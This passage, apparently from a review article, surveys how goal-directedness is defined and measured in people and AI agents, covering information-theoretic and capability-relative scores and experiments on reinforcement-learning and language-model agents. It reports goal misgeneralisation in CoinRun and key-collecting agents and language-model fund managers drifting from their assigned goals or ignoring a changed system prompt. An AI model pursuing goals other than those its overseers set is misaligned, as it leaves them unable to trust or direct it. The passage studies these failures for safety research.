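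Hommel and Wiers similarly write, just before their definition, that the criteria for an action "together represent the current goal". The driver's goal would then have been to reach the shops by a safe and easy road, and the drive to the office achieved only part of this goal.

For Simon, an action that violates a constraint is unacceptable, so the decision-maker must keep looking or relax the constraint. In Hommel's theory, an agent can trade criteria against one another, and so can select an action that misses part of the goal without first giving that part up. This fits ordinary compromises better than fixed constraints do, but it leaves open what the goal is once the agent has compromised.

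It makes more sense to count all the criteria that took part in selecting an action as part of its goal, including those the action didn't meet. If the goal consisted only of the criteria the action met, no action could ever fail to achieve its goal. Hommel's own theory has to allow for failure, because agents compare what they expected with what happened and correct their mistakes. If the wish to reach the shops was still active at the junction but too weak, it was part of the driver's goal, and the turn failed to satisfy it. If the wish had lapsed by then, it was no longer one of the criteria the driver was using to choose, although the driver would still recognise the result as a mistake.

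In a 2021 article, Hommel concludes that, if goals are a patchwork of selection criteria, it makes little sense to speak of "one" particular goal that drives someone's behaviour. One may still call all the active criteria together a goal, but they may contradict each other. Simon's set of constraints describes an action that the decision-maker hopes to find. No action can satisfy a contradictory set, so an agent who held one could never reach their goal, however well they chose.

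The two articles are compatible if "goal-directed" means only that some of the agent's criteria helped to select the action. But the action then has no single goal, and calling it goal-directed tells us little until someone names the criteria. The claim about all human behaviour also becomes much harder to establish, because a researcher would have to name at least one criterion in advance for each behaviour and show that it influenced the selection. Even if a tic or an absent-minded turn at a junction satisfies a criterion, that alone does not show that the criterion influenced the selection.

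## Measures of goal-directedness for artificial agents

Researchers can seldom list everything a person wants, so it is hard to show that one criterion influenced an action. This is easier with artificial agents, because a researcher can run them thousands of times in a purpose-built environment and record every choice. People who worry that AI systems may come to pursue harmful goals have used such experiments to try to measure how goal-directed a system is.

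### Lists of properties

Writers on AI safety often begin with a list of properties, and five ideas recur. A goal has to be narrower than just any ranking of outcomes, and attributing it to a system should help predict what the system does. A goal-directed system should also adapt when its surroundings change, consider long-term consequences, and make efficient progress towards its goal, though it need not be able to reach it. The long-term requirement comes mostly from AI safety, where long plans cause the most concern, and psychologists have never applied it to rats that press a lever for their next food pellet.

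Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, lists six abilities that contribute to goal-directedness: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system with all six would understand that it is part of the world, consider many possible plans, and choose between them by their outcomes, including distant ones. All its parts would work to carry out the chosen plan, and it would change the plan when circumstances changed. Flexibility is close to the criterion psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

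Few systems have all of these properties. A chess program plans and chooses moves by their outcomes, but has no self-awareness and no preferences about anything beyond the board. Ngo therefore treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and counts a system as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the list. This works for clear cases. It is less useful for comparing a cleaning robot that steers round any new obstacle but looks only a few seconds ahead with a program that follows a fixed ten-year investment plan, because the list provides no weights for comparing the robot's flexibility with the program's longer time horizon.

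Hommel holds that people are goal-directed all the time but act on a mix of criteria that may contradict one another. If he is right, people fall short on coherence despite being goal-directed, which makes coherence a questionable requirement. The lists also apply to agents rather than actions. The driver who ended up at the office has all six abilities to a fair degree, but that doesn't show whether the turn towards the office was goal-directed.

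*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to define and test AI agents, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. The test grades a system on five dimensions, which they chose by drawing on American case law and philosophical writing about intent: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. For purpose, a system is at level 0 if it only reacts, level 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and level 2 if it keeps a goal within one context or over a short period. Regulators or developers could use the levels as thresholds for managing risk. But the grade for purpose depends on how firmly a system holds a goal, so a high grade doesn't rule out that other criteria also influence what the system does.

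### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's view by measuring how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour. The researcher proposes a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it would be for the agent, and models an agent that pursues it. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the amount by which this model predicts the real agent's choices better than random guessing does:

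$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid x_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the probability of each action in each situation. At each decision $D$, the agent observes $x_D$ and has $n_D$ options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains model agents at every level of success at $U$. Each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, so the only assumption about the agent is that it pursues $U$. The researcher uses whichever model best predicts the agent's actions. For a single choice, these models have the exponential form used earlier for grasping a cup, with utility in place of the number of matched criteria.

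MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that finds cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. If the mouse goes the right way 90 per cent of the time, the best model does so too, and the score is

$$1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Perfectly predicting a choice between two equally likely options is worth 1 bit. The mouse scores 1 bit if it always finds the cheese, 0.28 bits if it does so 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

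### The goals a researcher allows

Suppose an agent chooses A in one context and B in another, and the two contexts are equally common. A utility function that always favours A scores 0 bits, as does one that always favours B, because the agent makes each choice half the time and neither function helps to predict which. A utility function that favours A in the first context and B in the second predicts every choice and scores 1 bit per decision. A researcher who considered only the first two functions would conclude that the agent acted at random, although by the third it is as goal-directed as it could be.

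If one context is much more common than the other, the researcher may not notice that anything is missing. The table gives scores in bits for three agents.

| Agent | Goal "always A" | Goal "A in the first context, B in the second" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses by context; contexts equally common | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses by context; first context 90% of the time | 0.53 | 1 |
| Chooses A 90% of the time in either context; first context 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.32 |

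When the researcher tests only "always A", an agent that follows the context perfectly gets the same score as one that prefers A but often slips. A driver who goes to the office nine mornings out of ten and deliberately goes to the shops on the tenth would look like someone who always wants to go to the office but sometimes gets lost.

Context matters most for agents that follow instructions. An assistant that fetches whatever its user asks for has no fixed target, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that its goal-directedness can be fully recognised only if the goal may refer to the instruction. But a researcher can't allow every possible goal, since any behaviour fits some utility function. They therefore define utility on chosen features of the world and leave out the agent's own actions. They warn that the score depends heavily on which features the researcher chooses, and that scoring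 a language model for its goals about the text it produces would be uninformative.

### Several criteria behind one choice

The measure has a different problem when several criteria affect the same choice. In the earlier illustration, someone with five criteria grasped a cup with the right hand 84 per cent of the time, with the left hand 11 per cent and with the right foot 4 per cent. Each criterion can serve as a utility function that equals 1 if the action meets it and 0 if not. With three options, the highest possible score is about 1.58 bits.

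| Goal attributed to the person | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Grasp | 0 |
| Cup | 0 |
| Successful | 0.38 |
| Fast | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.80 |
| All five, equally weighted | 0.83 |

"Grasp" scores zero, although grasping was the point of the movement, because all three options satisfy it, so it can't help predict which one the person takes. "Fast" and "easy" score the same because the right hand is the only option that satisfies either. To separate "fast" from "easy", a researcher would have to offer a movement that is fast but difficult. A researcher who tested only "fast" would seem to have explained almost everything, and would see no sign that the person also cared about ease and success. The individual scores also add up to far more than the score for all five criteria together, so they don't show each criterion's share in the action.

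MacDermott and colleagues found in an experiment that an agent's goal-directedness score is lower for goals that are easier to satisfy. Their simulated agent crossed a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal in the top right corner while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and, for each size, measured an agent that behaved optimally. The score fell as the goal grew, because more ways of behaving would have done well. This answers the complaint that vague criteria make Hommel and Wiers's definition too easy to satisfy, since a criterion that nearly every action meets would score close to zero.

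The score stayed high when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of supplying one. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been given. The best-fitting goal can therefore be more specific than the one the agent was built to pursue.

A state that an agent appears directed towards can also be a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. Suppose a driver can reach their desk only through the car park. Then the best hypothesis about where the driver wants to be in the car park predicts the drive at least as well as the best hypothesis about the desk. The goal-directedness score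 alone doesn't show that the driver would skip the car park if they could.

This measure describes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it actually meets, which is the most serious limitation when comparing it with the psychologists' tests. During training, a rat that presses a lever steadily for sucrose would score highly for the goal of getting sucrose, whether or not it would stop once the sucrose had made it ill. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing the situation and seeing which goal still predicts the behaviour. They leave this to future work, but outcome devaluation is an intervention of this kind.

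### Whether the agent uses the abilities it has

An agent can fail because it lacks ability rather than because it pursues something else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares the agent's gain over random behaviour with the gain it could have made by using its abilities fully:

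$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{attainable result} - \text{random result}}$$

An agent scores 0.75 if it earns 6 points where random behaviour would earn 0 and full use of its abilities would earn 8. An agent of modest ability scores 1 if it uses those abilities fully, even if another agent could have earned 20. A score above 1 means the researcher has underestimated what the agent can do.

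The mouse example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the mouse gains 1 point for finding the cheese and loses 1 for missing it. If it goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, it averages 0.6, while random movement averages 0. A mouse whose sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time could average at most 0.6, so its capability-relative score is 1. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell could have averaged 1, so its score is 0.6. MEG is 0.28 bits for both mice if the researcher records only where the cheese was. If the researcher also knows what each mouse smelled, MEG is 1 bit for the mouse with the poor sense of smell, because it always goes the way the smell indicates.

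Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. To estimate what a model could achieve, they tested each necessary skill separately, then simulated an agent that used all the skills as well as the model had in those tests.

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
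| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing one |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | The skills for cognitive effort, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights beforehand | All of the above |

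Each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, but the models could measure as often as they liked. If one block is 9 centimetres high and another is 10, a model that measures each block once would mistake the shorter one for the taller about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging four readings of each block would reduce this to about 7 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their small remaining gaps could have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured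 each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

A long conversation can make a language model perform worse, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain their poorer performance on the whole task. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, as one would expect if the score reflects something stable about a model. In a further test, a tower kept falling and the models could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores tended to rebuild more, but this didn't hold for the three Gemini models.

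Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better at gathering information when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its separate skills would have allowed.

These scores rest on the assumption that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model could have earned 10 points with full effort but held back in the skill tests, the researchers might estimate that it could earn only 8. A result of 6 would then score 0.75 instead of the correct 0.6. The assumption seems reasonable, because the models measured more carefully when measuring was all they had to do, but if it is wrong, the scores are upper estimates.

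### What a low score leaves open

Everitt and colleagues measure progress only towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either aim could conflict with careful measurement. A model that stopped after one measurement might have been trying to be brief, meeting one of its criteria at the expense of another. But it would get the same score if it had stopped without pursuing another goal.

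Two agents can get the same score for different reasons. One imaginary agent uses its full ability on three quarters of its attempts and acts at random on the rest. Another works steadily but always stops measuring early to keep its answer short. If each earns 6 of the 8 points it could attain, both score 0.75, although only the second was also serving another criterion, brevity. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to apply the desire test to brevity, which the original score left out. This would mean changing the value of brevity, perhaps by asking for a long and detailed answer, and seeing which agent improved.

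In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying a competing influence by introducing one themselves. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes one step at a time and compared each step with the best possible one. They also looked for signs of plans inside the model. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent. Three quarters of its mistaken steps led towards the key.

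The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association the model learned in training, since keys usually help players make progress in games. In Hommel and Wiers's terms, "as instructed" and something like "collect keys" would both have been selection criteria. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because fewer than 3 per cent of the model's steps were mistaken and some steps towards the goal would have led towards the key anyway.

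Another version offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Because the routes were the same length, taking the one with the key did not count as a mistake, and the share of correct steps was slightly higher with the key present than without it (76.0 against 74.3 per cent). An agent can therefore serve a second criterion without lowering its share of correct steps towards its given goal, as long as the two don't conflict. However, the model reached the goal slightly less often when the key was present (71.4 against 75.5 per cent of runs).

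Arghal and colleagues also found that the share of correct steps fell from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. This drop is better explained by the difficulty of the mazes than by the model becoming less goal-directed. Comparing an agent with a perfect one therefore confuses ability with goal-directedness, which is the problem Everitt and colleagues set out to avoid.

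### Sampling possible rewards

The measures so far require a researcher to propose a goal, or at least a set of possible goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to do without a specific proposal. They imagine producing policies in different ways. One way is to pick a policy completely at random. Another is to invent a random reward function, which assigns rewards to states of the environment or moves between them, and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

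$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{sampled by way of a reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{sampled at random})}$$

A policy scores 4 if it is produced four times as often from a reward as by the other procedure. Nobody can count these frequencies in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which procedure produced a given policy. If both procedures are equally common and the classifier assigns an 80 per cent probability to a policy having come from a reward, the score is again 4, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4.

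Goal-directedness can also be measured using sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere. An agent that earns a reward in only a few places has to look further ahead to reach one, so policies for sparse rewards should require more foresight. In tests on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy kept the agent in the same state. Policies that kept the agent moving, with many further states within reach, looked more goal-directed.

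A measure that compares sparse rewards with ordinary ones would probably rate someone who cares slightly about speed, comfort, company and scenery as less goal-directed than someone with a single distant aim, even if every action the first person took served several of those concerns. The first person resembles an agent with many small rewards, while the second resembles an agent with a sparse reward.

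Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, giving feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) of an answer, on ten random tokens, or on only one. A classifier trained to distinguish these copies by their internal activity on one set of problems could also distinguish, with some noise, copies trained on another set. The result shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model that receives feedback on one random token still only has to predict that token from the text before it, which requires no more foresight than usual.

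### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Much of their argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this piece, any piece, something to eat, or the cheese now rather than tomorrow. It may also have learned to look for something yellow. Each description can predict the same run, and they see no general way to decide which is the mouse's goal.

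They also offer some cases as counterexamples to the formulas. If a maze contains no cheese, or if every path leads to the same place, random movement does as well as any other. MEG is then 0 for every mouse, and Everitt and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero. These cases are weak objections. Nobody can learn what a mouse wants from a choice that makes no difference, so a measure should give zero or no value there.

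The example of two mice raises a more serious problem. When both mice want the same cheese and each can see the other, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. An observer who models that mouse as though it were alone would count the bluff as a mistake. The observer can treat the other mouse as part of the environment if it always behaves the same way, but not if each mouse adapts to what it expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can describe such cases, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This practical obstacle limits the use of existing measures, since AI agents increasingly deal with people and with one another, but it doesn't show that the agents have no goals to measure.

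Rajcic and Søgaard's philosophical objection starts from Dennett. If a goal is only an interpretation that helps to predict behaviour, and several interpretations predict it equally well, then a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They also reject the idea that the goal can be found in the system's internal states. In an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks, a classifier given only a network's weights could not identify the network's task. They acknowledge that the classifier's limits may explain this result, and the experiment is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals.

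The best reply accepts that the score is relative. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, such a measure "makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives". Once researchers have fixed the agent, the environment and the proposed goal, the score does not depend on who calculates it. The agent that chose A in 90 per cent of cases scores 0.53 bits for "always A". Researchers can also use experiments to settle many questions about how finely to describe a goal. For example, they can replace the cheese with something else yellow, much as Colwill and Rescorla made one food unattractive but not the other.

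Accepting this reply means giving up on a single number for how goal-directed an agent is without specifying a goal. This is no loss to anyone who thinks an action can be goal-directed with respect to one criterion and not another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But the reply doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about Dennett's view, since a goal can predict an action without having helped to select it.

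Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents want. Simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour that a score for one proposed goal would miss. However, an agent that keeps trying after a setback may do something different each time, so an observer needs some idea of what the agent is trying to achieve to recognise this as persistence.

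## What goals to attribute to trained networks and language-model agents

To score a trained system for goal-directedness, a researcher first has to propose a goal, and whatever the developers rewarded is often a bad guess. Reward strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, so a system can come to respond to anything that regularly accompanied success in training. If two features always appeared together, the system would have received the same reward for responding to either one, so it may end up responding to either, or to a mixture of both.

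Language-model agents acquire criteria from more places. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and picks up their habits. Developers then train it further on answers that graders prefer, which gives it a style, such as being brief or agreeable. When somebody uses the model as an agent, a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set the agent up) assigns it a goal, and users add requests. The text the agent is continuing also includes a record of its earlier actions.

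In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish states that a model carries in its weights, the numbers set by training, from states it carries in its context, the text in front of it. Starting a new conversation removes a criterion held in the context but not one held in the weights. This makes it an easy first check on where a criterion comes from, unless the agent keeps notes that it reads at every start.

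### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

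Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the researchers rewarded. They had rewarded the right goal, but "reach the coin" and "move right" led to the same moves and rewards throughout training, and "move right" seems to have been easier to learn.

More varied training largely prevented the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then handle a coin placed anywhere. However, an agent can keep pursuing a substitute target despite some evidence against it in training. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the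 top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to head for the corner. It still relied on location when the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner during training, and stopped doing so only when that region was quite large.

The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level could have learned either to move right or to reach the end wall. Each agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall or come back to it.

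The coin may still have had some influence, though on this evidence it was small at most. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes a trained agent that got the coin 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.50 per cent of the time. But it plausibly attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

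A game with keys and chests is a clearer case of mixed criteria. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When this ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. It still opened chests, so the rewarded goal kept some influence, but the agent had also come to pursue a means to that goal for its own sake. The language model that picked up useless keys in a maze behaved similarly.

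### Devaluation and fixed networks

Moving the coin resembles only part of the experiment that psychologists carry out on rats, because the psychologists also change what the outcome is worth. The full test for a machine would be to make an outcome worthless without retraining the system, remove the cues that used to accompany that outcome, and see what the system still does.

We can't give the CoinRun agent the first half of this test. After training, the network turns each picture of the game into probabilities for the possible moves, and nothing else affects what it does. The reward affected the network only during training, when it was used to adjust the weights. If a researcher now changes the coin's value from 10 to −10, the network receives the same pictures and makes the same moves, and it would do so even if it chose every move by careful planning. We would therefore learn nothing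 from its failing the test, just as we would learn nothing from a rat that kept pressing after the experimenter poisoned the food if the rat had never tasted the poisoned food.

The second half is still possible. Moving the coin and opening the wall each separated features that had always occurred together, and the results showed which feature the agent's moves depended on. This is evidence of what the agent tracks, but it doesn't show that the agent would stop tracking it if the outcome lost its value, because the agent has no way to register such a loss.

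A developer could build a network that receives, along with each picture, one number for what a coin is currently worth and another for a gem, and train it to play under many combinations of the two. A researcher could then test it on combinations it had not seen in training. A network that had only memorised responses to particular numbers should do badly, while one that used the numbers as values should go for whichever object was worth more.

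### Planning inside a network trained only on reward

Researchers can also look inside a fixed network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid of 64 squares. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network learned from 250 million steps of play. Its training is called "model-free" because it was given neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Psychologists also use this term for cached values, but here it describes the training and does not imply that the resulting behaviour is habitual.

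Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity. For each square, one classifier predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and some of these routes changed when they turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

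A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter route. They then altered the activity to represent the longer route and counted how often the agent solved the level by taking it. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in arbitrary directions.

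| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, meaningful change | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, arbitrary change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, meaningful change | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, arbitrary change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The arbitrary changes to the agent's path varied widely in their effects, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked well by chance. The best evidence is therefore the result for boxes in the third layer, where arbitrary changes almost never succeeded. This result shows that the represented route helped to select the moves, which watching the agent play could not have established. The researchers chose in advance which two kinds of information to look for, and they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in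 an ordinary environment.

The Sokoban agent is neither goal-directed nor habitual in the usual sense. It works out a route for each new board, which a fixed response to a stimulus could not do. But its goal is fixed. It has no input for the value of a box on a target, so it would keep solving puzzles after the solutions had become worthless. Training on reward alone can produce either a planner or a collection of reflexes, so it doesn't settle whether an agent is habitual. Nobody has yet shown which of these the CoinRun agent is.

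A fixed network can also have more than one goal. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese near the top right of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three features of the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors. The network's choice between the two targets therefore depended partly on context.

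One feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. An agent weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it should respond to the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal. This is close to Hommel's idea that what someone perceives can activate a criterion. It also means that "the network wants cheese" and "the network wants the corner" are both poor summaries.

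### Changing what an outcome is worth to a language-model agent

A language-model agent has an input for value, because people can tell it what matters. Researchers need a test that uses this input, since persistence alone is hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues considered treating the number of times a model measured a block as a sign of its commitment to the goal. They point out that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so this number cannot distinguish deliberate behaviour from habit.

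Suppose an agent has two tools that earn different kinds of token, and it has used both many times. The experimenter then gives it a notice that one kind of token can no longer be exchanged for anything, and lets it continue without seeing any further results. As with rats that have two levers, only a drop specific to the tool that earns the worthless token would show that the agent had connected that tool with the lost value. The experimenter can then repeat the test in a new conversation with the same notice and an explanation of the tools, but without the record of earlier use.

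| Use of the tool for worthless tokens, with the record | Without the record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | The tool's use depends on what the tokens are worth |
| Continues | Stops | The agent is continuing the pattern in its own record |
| Continues | Continues | Training or another instruction supports using the tool |
| Stops | Continues | The agent needed the record to learn what the tool does |

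If the experimenter changes the value by making each use of the tool earn nothing, and the agent can see this, it may stop because using the tool no longer earns a reward. Psychologists avoid this by withholding the food during the test. A notice that the value has changed also avoids it, but raises a different problem, because language models have read a great deal about how people respond when something loses its value. Schulz and Scheuber argue that a model's response to a text may only continue the text in the way its training makes likely. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. They suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text.

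This objection is serious for the claim that a model is anxious, but less so for the claim that it meets a particular criterion for goal-directed behaviour. If an agent reliably stops pursuing an outcome once the outcome is worthless, its behaviour depends on the outcome's value, even if it learned this from stories about people. It might not do the same in a situation that no text describes, but experimenters can reduce that doubt by testing it with unfamiliar tools and invented tokens.

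### Drift from an assigned goal

Research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions, has come closest to such a test. Arike and colleagues (2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens in their *Technical Report*. All the agents they evaluated drifted more in settings that put pressure on them and required them to adapt over a long period, though some kept to their goals much better than others.

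*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated stock market with newer models. The agent manages a fund, and its system prompt instructs it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. No stock serves both goals. News items and messages from interested parties push the agent towards the other goal. If the agent has invested all its money, its drift is the share held in stocks that don't serve its assigned goal.

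Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly did. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. For the others, the earlier actions apparently acted as a separate criterion, something like "carry on as before".

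In one of these experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt, without announcing the change, to make low emissions the goal instead of profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually did.

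Menon and colleagues suggest that the models may not have noticed the new prompt, or may have noticed it but given more weight to what they were already doing. Only the second would be a failure of the desire test, because a model that missed the change would be like a rat that doesn't yet know its food has gone bad. Asking the agent afterwards what its goal was would help to distinguish the two. The result is also hard to interpret because the record of earlier trades was still there, and the messages, which always opposed the current goal, were now urging the agent to make a profit. A researcher could remove each in turn to see which had kept the agent pursuing its old goal.

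Different failures can also produce the same drift score. After taking over a long run that had favoured green stocks for a time, many models correctly put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they already held. If an agent inherits 100 units in the wrong stocks and invests 10 new units correctly in each of the next ten quarters, its drift is 0.5, the same as that of an agent that keeps dividing everything equally between the two kinds of stock. Yet the first agent's purchases all serve the assigned goal, and it may only be reluctant to sell what it has. A similar failure in GPT-5-mini had a simpler cause, as it disappeared when the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, was available to invest.

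Menon and colleagues tested how much weight models give to their system prompts by adding a user message that directly contradicted the prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had drifted badly elsewhere. The Gemini models had resisted drift better, but they usually obeyed the user in this test. A model can therefore rank its instructions above a user's request and still give way to its own past behaviour, so the weight of a criterion has to be measured against a particular competing influence. That weight may also depend on the setting. The effect of an inherited record changed when the researchers replaced the stock market with a simulated emergency room, though they regard this evidence as preliminary.

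### A steady wrong aim or incoherence

An agent that departs from its goal need not be pursuing another one. It may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which of these better describes the errors of current models. They give a model the same problem at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure is the share that changes:

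$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a score close to 1 means a model's errors are almost entirely inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because long attempts at a problem were about as accurate as short attempts at the same problem, yet their errors were clearly less consistent.

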